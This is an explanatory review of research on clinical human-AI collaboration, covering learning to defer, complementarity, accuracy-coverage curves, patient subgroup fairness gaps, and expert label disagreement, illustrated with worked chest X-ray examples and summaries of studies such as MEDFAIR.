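# Benchmarks for Clinical Human-AI Collaboration: Measuring Fairness, Deferral, Complementarity and Expert Disagreement Together

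## How clinicians and AI share a diagnosis, and what there is to measure

In clinical human-AI collaboration, clinicians share diagnostic work with software trained on past cases. Much of the research concerns medical images, such as chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. A hospital using such software must decide which cases a clinician still reads. It will also want to know whether clinicians and software together will do better than either alone, whether all groups of patients will fare equally well, and what to count as the right answer when experts disagree. Researchers usually study such questions with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with reference answers and an agreed way of scoring, so that anyone can test another method and compare the results.

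Clinicians' time is scarce. Chest X-rays account for around 40% of diagnostic imaging. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, where an estimated 330,000 X-rays are waiting more than 30 days for a report.

### Three ways to decide one chest X-ray

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient's chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The AI can decide alone, in which case the software classifies the film and the report goes out without a clinician looking at it. The company Oxipit has a European CE mark for software that does this with films that show no abnormality, though Nash and colleagues point out that UK rules on medical radiation still require a human operator to sign the report. The clinician can also decide alone, in which case the software passes the film to a radiologist,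 who reads it without seeing any AI output (an unassisted read). Or the two can decide together, either with the radiologist reading the film alongside the AI's output (an assisted read) or with a program merging their two answers.

Deciding together saves a modest amount of time. In *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong cites a trial with 22 radiologists and nearly 12,000 films in which an AI assistant cut reading time from about 189 seconds to 160. When the AI decides a film alone, the radiologist spends no time on it.

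In learning to defer, researchers train a system to decide, for each case, whether the AI answers or passes the case to a human. In learning to complement, they train it to combine the AI's answer with a human's on the same case. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, calls the component that routes cases a gating function and lists rejection, deferral and abstention policy as synonyms. Papers on deferral often call it a rejector.

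### The rule for deferring

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, use just such an example, a radiologist and a classifier looking for pneumonia. Write x for the film and y for the true answer. The classifier m turns the film into an answer m(x). The human h gives an answer h(z), where z is whatever the radiologist has to go on: the film, but perhaps also a referral letter or an earlier scan that the software never receives. The rejector r(x) takes the value 0 when the AI's answer stands and 1 when the case goes to the human. A wrong final answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, so the average loss of the whole system is

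L(m, r) = E[ 1{m(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{h(z) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. The classifier's error counts when r = 0, and the human's when r = 1.

The best rejector follows quickly. If the choice on one film has no effect on any other, the average is lowest when the expected loss on every single film is as low as possible. On a single film there are only two expected losses to choose between: P(m(x) ≠ y | x) for letting the AI's answer stand, and P(h(z) ≠ y | x) for deferring. So r(x) should equal 1 exactly when

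P(h(z) ≠ y | x) ≤ P(m(x) ≠ y | x)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this, and noted that one can add a charge for asking the expert. With a constant charge c for the human's time, the rule becomes: defer when the expected loss saved is at least c, or

P(m(x) ≠ y | x) − P(h(z) ≠ y | x) ≥ c

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition in this form and traces it to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer.

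If the AI is wrong 30% of the time on films like the coughing man's and the radiologist 12%, deferring prevents an average of 0.18 errors per film. If the hospital counts a radiologist's reading as equivalent to a twentieth of a wrong diagnosis (c = 0.05), the film goes to the radiologist; at c = 0.20, the AI keeps it. Uncertainty in the AI's answer does not by itself justify deferring. If the AI is wrong 40% of the time on some murky film and the radiologist 45%, the AI's answer should stand. The simple loss treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad, which no clinician would accept, but the general version in Mozannar and Sontag's paper allows a different penalty for each kind of mistake.

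A rejector can't observe these probabilities directly, so it has to estimate them from past films that have both a reader's answer and a reference standard, such as an expert consensus or the result of later follow-up. Such data are expensive to collect, so many experiments instead use a simulated expert, a program that stands in for the clinician, usually by corrupting the correct label at a set rate. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) describes this as the current standard in the field. Clinicians' reliability can also change, so a rejector that has learned how well a radiologist read last year may misjudge how well the same radiologist reads now. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) therefore replaces the expert's fixed reliability in the rule with one that depends on time.

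### Whether the pair beats its members

Complementarity means that the human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI alone. Outperforming the unaided human is much easier. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person with a more accurate AI can do so by copying its every answer, which raises the question of why the person is involved.

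Take 100 films that both the AI and a radiologist have read:

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 82 | 8 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 |

The AI scores 90 and the radiologist 88. A team that scores 89 does better than the radiologist alone but does not achieve complementarity, because the AI alone scores higher. A perfect rejector would score 96, because both are wrong on only four films. If all ten of the AI's errors had been among the radiologist's twelve, no routing could have scored above 90.

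Steyvers and Kumar separate two causes of failure. Sometimes the pair has no potential for complementarity, because one party is far more accurate than the other and their errors coincide too much. In other cases the potential exists, but the human relies on the AI at the wrong moments. When the two confer, they may exceed the ceiling of 96, and if there are more than two possible diagnoses, they can settle on one that neither had proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition.

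Complementarity is hard to achieve in practice. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* pooled experiments from many fields and found that, on average, the combinations did not outperform the better of the human and the AI. A reanalysis of its 74 studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, so the average may underestimate how well AI combines with clinicians who do see how their patients fare. However, the studies with and without feedback also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require experiments that vary feedback directly.

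Routing cases between clinicians and AI can improve accuracy even when assisting clinicians on every case does little. Sun and colleagues used real radiologists' reads of 324 chest X-rays and a rejector that routed each case to the AI alone, an unassisted read or an assisted read. When a single option was used for every case, accuracy was 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for unassisted reads and 92.3% for assisted reads. Routing among all three raised it to 97.5%. Routing between only the AI and unassisted reads gave 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

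The 97.5% needs careful reading because Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' answers into one composite reader, which no hospital can put on duty. A rejector given only the name of the finding (such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs) did as well as any rejector given the film itself. The gain therefore seems to come from learning which findings the radiologists and the AI each read better, more than from telling easy films from hard ones.

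### Coverage and the accuracy-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides without a human. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial model on 63,083 films from five British hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the software processed real patients' films without affecting their care. It called 12,422 of them normal. If those reports had gone out unread, coverage would have been 20%. Experts who reviewed the discrepancies found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the films but about 0.25% of those the AI would have decided, which is the relevant rate for a patient whose film no radiologist sees.

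Coverage, the share of cases that AI handles without a human reader, means little unless errors are reported with it. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in which coverage ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The software with 99.8% coverage missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal films. The reviewers rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias.

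An accuracy-coverage curve plots the accuracy of the whole system at each level of coverage. In the 100-film example, the radiologist would correct the AI's wrong answer on six films and replace its right answer with a wrong one on eight. If a decent but imperfect rejector defers 20 films, including five of those six and one of those eight, the system scores 90 + 5 − 1 = 94. If it defers 50, including all six and three of the eight, the score is 90 + 6 − 3 = 93. If it defers all 100, the score is the radiologist's own, 90 + 6 − 8 = 88.

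| Coverage | Films deferred | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90 |
| 80% | 20 | 94 |
| 50% | 50 | 93 |
| 0% | 100 | 88 |

The curve rises above both of its ends, so routing alone achieves complementarity. A rejector that deferred at random would, on average, produce a straight line from 90 to 88. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area beneath it, which is about 91.7 for this rejector and 89 for the random one. The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it weights all levels of coverage equally, including those a given hospital could never use.

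Coverage also depends on what counts as a case. Sun and colleagues' best system deferred 38.2% of its decisions, which makes its coverage 61.8%. But it made a separate decision for each of up to 14 findings per film, and a radiologist has to open the film even if only one finding is deferred.

### A limit for the department and a limit for each reader

The deferral rule required that the choice on one film not affect any other. That condition fails when the radiologist's time is limited, because each deferred film takes a place that another could have had. The simplest remedy is to cap the overall deferral rate, P(r(x) = 1) ≤ β. Mozannar and colleagues call this a coverage constraint, since it is equivalent to requiring coverage of at least 1 − β. Under this cap, the best policy is to rank the films by how much deferral would reduce expected loss, then defer from the top of the ranking until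 the cap is reached. This is the same as raising the charge c until only as many films qualify as the cap allows.

However, a department's reading time is split among particular people on particular shifts. Suppose 100 films arrive in a morning, at most 30% can be deferred, and three radiologists have time for 12, 10 and 8. A rejector that rates the first radiologist best on every film will send that person all 30 deferred films, which meets the cap but leaves 18 without a reader. A capacity constraint limits how many cases a given clinician can read in a given period. It turns deferral into a matching problem, in which an easier film may have to go to the second-best reader so that the best reader has time for a harder one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) addresses this problem with a rejector that selects the individual reader rather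 than only choosing between human and machine.

### Gaps between patient groups

A subgroup gap is a difference in performance between patient groups defined by, for example, sex, age, race or skin tone. The gap can be in how well the model ranks patients or in the errors it makes at a given cut-off.

Most classifiers output a score, and the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the sick from the healthy. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen film with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen film without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, computes the AUC within each group and takes the difference. A threshold turns the score into a yes or no, which gives two rates to compare. Sensitivity is the share of films with the disease that the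 model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy films that it flags. *KAISEN* computes the difference between the groups in each rate and takes the larger one.

The two sorts of gap can come apart completely. In this small example the scores in group B run 0.25 lower throughout, and the threshold is 0.5 for everyone:

| | Scores with pneumonia | Scores without | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
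|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.30 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Group B | 0.65, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.05 | 1 | 50% | 0% |

The ranking is perfect in both groups, so the AUC gap is zero. But the model misses half the pneumonia cases in group B and none in group A.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. It compared 133 classifiers on more than 700,000 images. Two of the hospitals had recorded race, and within each of them none of the 117 chest X-ray models showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC. The groups did differ significantly in their errors at the shared threshold, which an audit of AUC alone would have missed. This matters for the remedy, because a hospital can change a threshold without retraining the model. However, the finding rests on two hospitals, and a gap may still exist even if it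 isn't statistically significant, especially in a small group. *KAISEN* stresses that sensitivity is estimated only from the patients who have the disease.

When a clinician and an AI share the work, patients are affected by differences between groups in the accuracy of the final answers, whoever gave them. Mozannar and colleagues therefore require the team's error rate to be equal across groups. The team's error rates can differ greatly from those of the AI alone. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case with two populations, where the expert makes no errors on the larger one and the classifier is too simple to fit both. The best plan is to leave the larger population to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller. Tested alone, that classifier would seem very unfair to the larger population, although none of those patients would receive its answer.

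### When the experts disagree

All these measures require a reference label y, and for many images the only one available comes from other experts' opinions. Multi-rater labels record each expert's answer separately. The usual shortcut is a majority vote, which keeps only the most common answer.

Suppose three radiologists read ten films for pneumonia. They all agree that it is present on three films and absent on four. Two of the remaining films split two to one in favour of pneumonia, and one splits two to one against. A majority vote labels five films as pneumonia and five as no pneumonia, and the labels on the three contested films then look as certain as those on the other seven.

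To say how far the readers agree, one can count pairs. On a unanimous film every pair of readers agrees, and on a split film one pair in three does, which gives an average agreement of 0.80. Some of that would arise by luck. Of the 30 answers, 14 were "pneumonia" and 16 were not, so two answers drawn at random would match about half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

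κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the three readers had unanimously cleared seven films and split two to one against pneumonia on the other three, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa would fall to −0.11. In screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, readers can have a low kappa even if they seldom disagree.

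The choice of label affects the deferral rule. When a panel splits two to one on a film, a member picked at random has a one-in-three chance of disagreeing with the majority label. The rule counts that disagreement as a human error, though later follow-up might prove the dissenter right. A reader who helped to make the label also gets credit for agreeing with his own vote, so Mozannar and colleagues suggest using a consensus of three or more radiologists for y and a different radiologist for h. Some disagreement is unrelated to skill. Nash and colleagues note that the profession has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray, and that one research team kept a separate category of "unremarkable" for films with minor, insignificant findings.

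A hospital that wants to know whether an arrangement works needs all of these measurements on the same cases. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, reviewed the literature and found no benchmark that evaluates fairness, deferral and complementarity, workload limits, and disagreement between raters together. They say that work on deferral began with small sets of everyday photographs and simulated experts, and that fairness benchmarks leave the clinician out. The same paper introduces FairHAI, a benchmark for accuracy, fairness and clinician involvement, which gave them a reason to find a gap, so their claim has to be checked against each earlier benchmark.

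## Fairness and deferral together: the experiments of Madras and colleagues

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018) introduced learning to defer and tested whether deferral could make decisions fairer. The paper aimed to improve on rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty per case. Because that penalty doesn't depend on who answers instead, the model may pass a case to a doctor who is even more likely to get it wrong.

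### A penalty for unequal errors

Madras and colleagues train the model but have to take as given the outside decision-maker who receives its deferred cases and may have information that it lacks. Their loss resembles the one given earlier for a classifier and rejector, with the charge for deferring written in and a fairness penalty added:

L = average of [ (1 − s) · ℓ(model) + s · ℓ(decision-maker) + γ · s ] + α · D

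Here s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers, ℓ is the loss from the model's or the decision-maker's answer, and γ is a penalty for passing. If the decision-maker had the same loss on every case, the middle term would be another fixed penalty for passing, and the formula would reduce to rejection learning.

The last term is the fairness penalty. Madras and colleagues adopted equalized odds, a standard under which two groups must have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR), the share of sick patients whom the system misses. D is the average of the two differences:

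D = ½ ( |FPR₀ − FPR₁| + |FNR₀ − FNR₁| )

Suppose the system raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients in group A and 10% in group B, and misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 30% in group B. Then D = ½ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15. The weight α sets how much accuracy the system may give up to reduce D.

D counts errors in the final answers, whether the model or the doctor gave them. Training can reduce D by improving the model's own answers or by changing which patients' cases it passes to the doctor. If the doctor is biased against one group, the model can answer more of that group's cases itself.

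Researchers must know which group each training patient belongs to in order to compute D. One version of the method also needs the group when it makes a decision, because it passes any case whose score falls between a lower and an upper threshold, and each group has its own pair of thresholds. The other version, a neural network that learns when to pass, needs the group only in training. Even this requirement can be hard to meet for race, which only two of the hospitals in the comparison of 133 imaging classifiers had recorded.

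### Three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues used two datasets. COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. Heritage Health contains patients' insurance claims, prescriptions and laboratory tests. The task was to predict whether a patient's Charlson index, a score of accompanying illnesses linked to the risk of death, was above zero, with age (over or under 70) as the protected attribute. The test sets contained 3,309 defendants and 20,044 patients.

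Real decisions were hard to obtain, so the team trained a second neural network to play the decision-maker and gave it one extra piece of information. For patients, this was the main condition, such as a stroke or pneumonia. For defendants, it was whether they had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the correct answer for everyone who had. The extra information cut the error rate from 29% for the model to 24% for the simulated decision-maker on COMPAS, and from 21% to 16% on Heritage Health. To make a highly biased decision-maker, the team trained the network with α = −0.1, which rewarded a wider gap. To make an inconsistent one, they flipped its answers with 30% probability for younger defendants on COMPAS and for men on Heritage Health.

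When the decision-maker was accurate but ignored fairness, learning to defer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the fairness gap than rejection learning did. The advantage was largest when the model passed many cases to the decision-maker. Madras and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to a smaller fairness gap, since the decision-maker was already accurate.

The deferring model kept its advantage with the biased decision-maker. On COMPAS it passed cases from the two racial groups to the decision-maker at different rates and passed fewer overall, mostly under a fifth of all cases. Rejection learning could not adapt in this way because its training does not use the decision-maker's record.

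The inconsistent decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best deferring systems were more accurate than either, which is complementarity. They achieved this by deferring more cases from the subgroup on which the decision-maker was reliable. However, the main experiment in this scenario was run without the fairness penalty and reports accuracy, not the gap. Madras and colleagues did examine the worst-served of four subgroups, and the most accurate deferring models also served it best. In an appendix, they turn the penalty on and again find a better trade-off. But the appendix text refers to the inconsistent decision-maker and the caption refers to the accurate one, so the effect on the gap in this scenario remains uncertain.

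The size of these effects is also hard to state because the results are mostly charts, and the charts for the accurate and biased decision-makers show only the settings that no other setting beat on both accuracy and fairness.

No clinician took part in the experiments, which is a larger limitation. Random flips imitate human error only crudely, because radiologists tend to miss particular kinds of findings. The decision-maker never sees the model's answer before giving its own, so the experiments don't cover assisted reads. Madras and colleagues treat each case's single label as the truth, so the experiments can't measure disagreement between raters. The penalty γ makes passing rarer, but nothing limits how many cases one person receives.

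### How abstaining can widen a gap

A hospital could use a simpler method and let the software answer only when it is confident, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that this can worsen results for the patients the software already serves badly.

One of their five datasets contains 156,848 chest X-rays for detecting pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on tubes and other devices and miss the fluid in patients without them. Detection matters most for these patients because they may not have been treated yet.

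Suppose 200 films all show an effusion, and a tube is visible on half of them. The model is sure of its answer on 70 films with a tube and 50 without. The figures below are invented to show the mechanism:

| Right answers | With a tube | Without a tube | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers every film | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| AI answers only when sure | 68 of 70 (97%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |

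Abstaining raises average accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on films without a tube and widens the gap from 30 points to 43. Abstaining raises accuracy only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. With a tube, it removes 8 of 10 wrong answers and 22 of 90 right ones. Without a tube, it removes 17 of 40 wrong answers and 33 of 60 right ones, because many of the wrong answers have high confidence.

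Jones and colleagues describe this with a margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of that confidence when it is wrong. A higher threshold removes the answers with margins nearest zero. They proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the bell curve, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if the model is right on more than half of that group's cases before abstaining, and lowers it otherwise. Real margin distributions can be lopsided, however. In the X-ray data, the worst group started above one half but had a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more.

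The accuracy gap between groups could widen even when abstaining helped every group. On a language task, halving coverage raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the next worst from 77% to 95%. The most effective remedy was to train the model to minimize its loss on the worst-off group. Abstaining then helped all groups at similar rates. This remedy again requires group labels in training.

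The groups in the X-ray data are defined by devices, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap by sex, age or race. It also doesn't include anyone reading the films on which the model abstains, which could change the result in a hospital. In the example of 200 films, suppose a radiologist reads the 80 unsure ones. If she is right on 90% of them in both groups, the final scores are 95 with a tube and 72 without, and the gap shrinks to 23 points. If she is right on 90% of those with a tube but only 60% of those without, the scores are 95 and 57, and the gap is 38 points. The AI behaves identically in both cases, so testing it alone could not reveal the difference.

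### Several experts, simulated and real

The outcome thus depends on who receives the deferred cases, and most departments have several people who could receive them. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a classifier together with a deferrer that gives each expert a weight for each case and combines their answers. They added two fair versions, a balanced one that counts every group equally in the loss regardless of size, and a minimax one that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, much like the training remedy that Jones and colleagues used.

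They tested these on tweets, not medical data. The task was to spot offensive language, and the groups were posts in African-American English and all other posts. In the first experiment, on about 25,000 tweets, they simulated 20 experts, 15 less accurate on African-American English and five less accurate on the rest. In the second, they paid 170 crowd workers to label 1,471 tweets, collecting about ten labels per tweet.

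| Accuracy | Simulated experts: African-American English | Simulated experts: other posts | Real annotators: African-American English | Real annotators: other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 96% | 86% | 80% | 76% |
| Plain deferral | 97% | 89% | 83% | 87% |
| Balanced version | 98% | 92% | 81% | 87% |
| Minimax version | 97% | 98% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated experts, the minimax version reduced a ten-point gap to one point. With real annotators, deferral still improved accuracy, but neither fair version differed significantly from plain deferral in its accuracy on either group.

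The crowd workers were almost as biased as the simulated experts. Most did better on one dialect than the other, typically by seven or eight points. However, 92 did better on one dialect and 75 on the other, so their biases largely cancelled out, leaving a smaller gap to remove. The method also had little data on each worker, since each had labelled only 50 to 100 tweets. Keswani and colleagues suggest that it may need more past answers from each expert. A hospital would have the same problem with a newly hired radiologist.

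Consulting fewer people didn't work well with the real annotators either. In the simulation, committees of five did about as well as the full panel. With the crowd workers, committees needed about 60 members to match or beat the classifier alone, which is not feasible for reading X-rays. To keep the system from relying on one strong expert, Keswani and colleagues left out experts at random while training on the simulated data, which spreads the work but doesn't limit how much of it any one expert receives.

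The method also needs correct labels that don't depend on the experts. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) drops that requirement and trains the system on noisy labels from the same experts who will receive the deferred cases. This is closer to what a hospital faces when its only reference is its own radiologists' opinion. If most of the experts share a bias, it can enter the labels too, where it is hard to detect.

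### Fairness as a constraint

A penalty such as α · D makes a gap costly but doesn't rule it out. Mozannar and colleagues instead built their two constraints, the cap β on deferral and equal team error rates across groups, into a single optimization. For n training cases, it chooses a linear classifier and a linear rejector to minimize the number of errors

Σ [ (1 − rᵢ) · tᵢ + rᵢ · 1{hᵢ ≠ yᵢ} ]

where rᵢ is 1 if case i goes to the human and tᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong. The product (1 − rᵢ) · tᵢ is awkward for standard solvers. But both quantities are 0 or 1, so it equals max(0, tᵢ − rᵢ), which a solver can handle with linear inequalities. It can then find the exact optimum on the training data, although the time it takes limits the method to datasets of moderate size.

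Equal error rates are a weaker requirement than equalized odds. If the team makes ten errors per 100 patients in each of two groups, it meets this requirement even if all ten are missed pneumonias in one group and false alarms in the other.

Mozannar and colleagues assembled five datasets with real human labels: 10,000 everyday photographs, 1,200 photographs distorted by noise, 25,000 tweets, about 1,000 COMPAS defendants, and about 4,000 chest X-rays labelled for four conditions. They report accuracy and coverage but do not test the fairness constraint. Yet Madras and colleagues had already measured a racial gap on COMPAS data, and Keswani and colleagues had measured a dialect gap on tweets from the same source as the 25,000 used here.

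The X-ray results also call for some caution, because the reference label is a consensus of several annotations and the human answer is one of those annotations, picked at random. This goes against the researchers' own advice to keep the reader separate from the panel, and it probably makes the human look more accurate. For two of the four conditions, no method produced a human-AI team that beat the human alone, and the researchers' method simply deferred to the human.

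*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses fraud detection to illustrate further problems with using any of these methods in practice. Learning to defer requires a human answer for every training case and, if there are several experts, an answer from each of them. But analysts normally review only the few transactions that are hardest for the software to classify, perhaps 5%. Extrapolating from those cases to the rest is risky because they are not a random sample.

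Leitão and colleagues also object to training the classifier and the rejector together. The classifier learns to do well on the cases it keeps and may be useless on the ones it passes on, so it can't advise the person who receives them. If staff are absent, the software has to answer cases it never learned to handle. This could also be unfair. In Mozannar and Sontag's example of two populations, the expert takes the larger one and the classifier is fitted to the smaller, so a staff shortage would leave the larger population with a classifier that was not fitted to it. Finally, the methods don't account for how many cases each person has time for.

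Leitão and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most work on learning to defer considered fairness, with Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 paper among the exceptions. How far that remains true is unclear, but newer methods that set fairness aside are easy to find. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define deferral to several experts as a trade-off between accuracy and computational cost, without including differences between groups. Soen and colleagues tested their 2026 method on medical and other images, with neural networks as the experts. They warn that deferral could affect the fairness of the whole system, acknowledge that their method has no explicit fairness constraints, and leave both fairness and limits on calls to the expert for future work.

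## Fairness with and without the physician: MEDFAIR and the skin-tone experiment

Together, a large benchmark of imaging models and an experiment with 848 specialists and generalists suggest that a hospital can't check its software for gaps between patient groups in advance and assume the result will hold once physicians begin using it. If it could, it would matter less that many deferral methods ignore fairness.

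### Eleven ways to train a model

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared training methods meant to reduce the gaps between patient groups in medical imaging models. Earlier papers had tested such methods on different data and with different measures of fairness, so their results could not show which worked best. MEDFAIR runs all of them on the same ten public datasets:

| Type of image | Datasets and number of images | Patient groups |
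|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR (370,955), CheXpert (222,793) | Age, sex, race |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k (16,012) | Skin type |
| Skin | HAM10000 (9,948) | Age, sex |
| Heart and lung CT | OL3I (8,139), COVID-CT-MD (308) | Age, sex |
| Retina | PAPILA (420) | Age, sex |
| Retina | OCT (384) | Age |
| Brain MRI | ADNI 1.5T (550), ADNI 3T (110) | Age, sex |

Each model answers a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether a mole is malignant. Of the eleven training methods, the ordinary one minimizes average error and ignores patient groups. Among the other ten, resampling shows the model small groups as often as large ones, and several methods are meant to remove information about the patient's group from the model's internal representation of the image. GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst-off group, the approach that worked best for Jones and colleagues. SWAD, which was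 designed to improve performance on unfamiliar data rather than fairness, averages the model's weights over many points in training.

Researchers usually train many candidate models with each method and keep one, so the rule for choosing it also affects fairness. Suppose that a method has produced three candidates and that four-fifths of the patients belong to group A:

| | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | Weighted average | Worst group | Distance from ideal |
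|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.892 | 0.78 | 0.080 |
| Model 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.880 | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| Model 3 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.852 | 0.85 | 0.070 |

A developer who looks at overall performance keeps model 1, and one who looks at the worst-off group keeps model 3. Under Zong and colleagues' remaining rule, the developer treats the best AUC that any candidate reached in each group (here 0.92 and 0.86) as the ideal and keeps the candidate nearest to it, which is model 2. With ordinary training, choosing by the worst-off group instead of overall performance significantly improved that group's AUC without significantly lowering overall AUC. A developer can make this change without a new training method.

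The training methods themselves made less difference. Across more than 7,000 training runs, none of the ten alternatives was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-off group or the gap between groups. This held for images from the same source as the training data and for images from elsewhere. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on same-source images but below it on the others. SWAD ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC, but it sometimes widened the gap between groups because it helped the better-off group more.

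The test could miss a modest improvement, so the methods may still be useful even though there was no significant winner. It compares average ranks over at most 20 combinations of dataset and patient attribute. With eleven methods, two average ranks must differ by more than three places to count as different.

Zong and colleagues measure performance in the worst-off group as well as the gap between groups, because a method can close the gap by performing worse on the better-off group, which philosophers call levelling down. They suggest prioritising the worst-off group in diagnosis, and the gap when a hospital is rationing resources such as intensive-care beds. Both priorities apply to deferral, which is part of diagnosis and also rations radiologists' time.

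*FairMedFM* (2024) extended this kind of benchmark to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. It covers 20 models and 17 datasets, some of which require the model to outline a structure in the image.

### Equal ranking, unequal errors

MEDFAIR also reports error rates, but it compares methods by AUC. For race, at least, the larger differences seem to be in error rates when a model uses the same threshold for every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, a 2026 comparison of 133 classifiers, found this after setting each model's threshold to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set. In MIMIC-CXR, false positive rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the 117 chest X-ray models, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 films without the finding. In CheXpert, the difference was significant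 in 54 models, with a median of six per 100.

Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model raised a false alarm on 13% of healthy films from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. It caught 50% of findings in the Hispanic or Latino group and 70% in the White group. However, films with a given finding are much scarcer than films without it, and none of the race differences in sensitivity within a hospital was significant on its own.

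Different pretraining hardly changed this. Within hospitals, the median racial difference in false positive rate was 9.6 points for models pretrained on racially balanced data and 9.3 for models built on a network with random weights. This fits MEDFAIR's finding that special training methods bring little benefit.

The 2026 comparison also gives a reason to discount some of the gaps in MEDFAIR. Because each group's AUC comes from a limited number of patients, the gap between the best and worst groups is nearly always above zero, even if the model serves all groups equally well. In MIMIC-CXR, the median race gap in AUC was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced about 0.046. Chance must account for more in datasets with only a few hundred images. Pooling hospitals can also mislead. When the researchers combined patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race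 difference in AUC, though none had within a single hospital. Differences in the hospitals' mixes of patients probably explain part of this.

Thresholds don't explain every gap. AUC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so the ranking itself is often worse for some age groups. No measure differed significantly by skin type, but only 689 test images showed the two darkest types. In the typical model, a race gap in AUC had to be about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR or 0.065 in CheXpert to reach significance.

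Thresholds matter for deferral because many systems use one to decide which patients a clinician sees. Suppose the software reports every film that scores below 0.20 as normal and passes the rest to a radiologist. The two groups below each have five patients with pneumonia and five without, and the scores in group B run 0.10 lower:

| | Scores with pneumonia | Scores without | Films the radiologist reads | Pneumonias reported as normal |
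|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.25, 0.28, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Group B | 0.15, 0.18, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 5 |

The AUC is 0.96 in both groups, so an audit would find nothing wrong whether it used AUC or the equity-scaled AUC, which penalizes AUC gaps between groups. Yet two sick patients in group B get a normal report that no radiologist has checked. Even a perfect radiologist couldn't correct those reports, because she never receives the films. She spends most of her time on group A.

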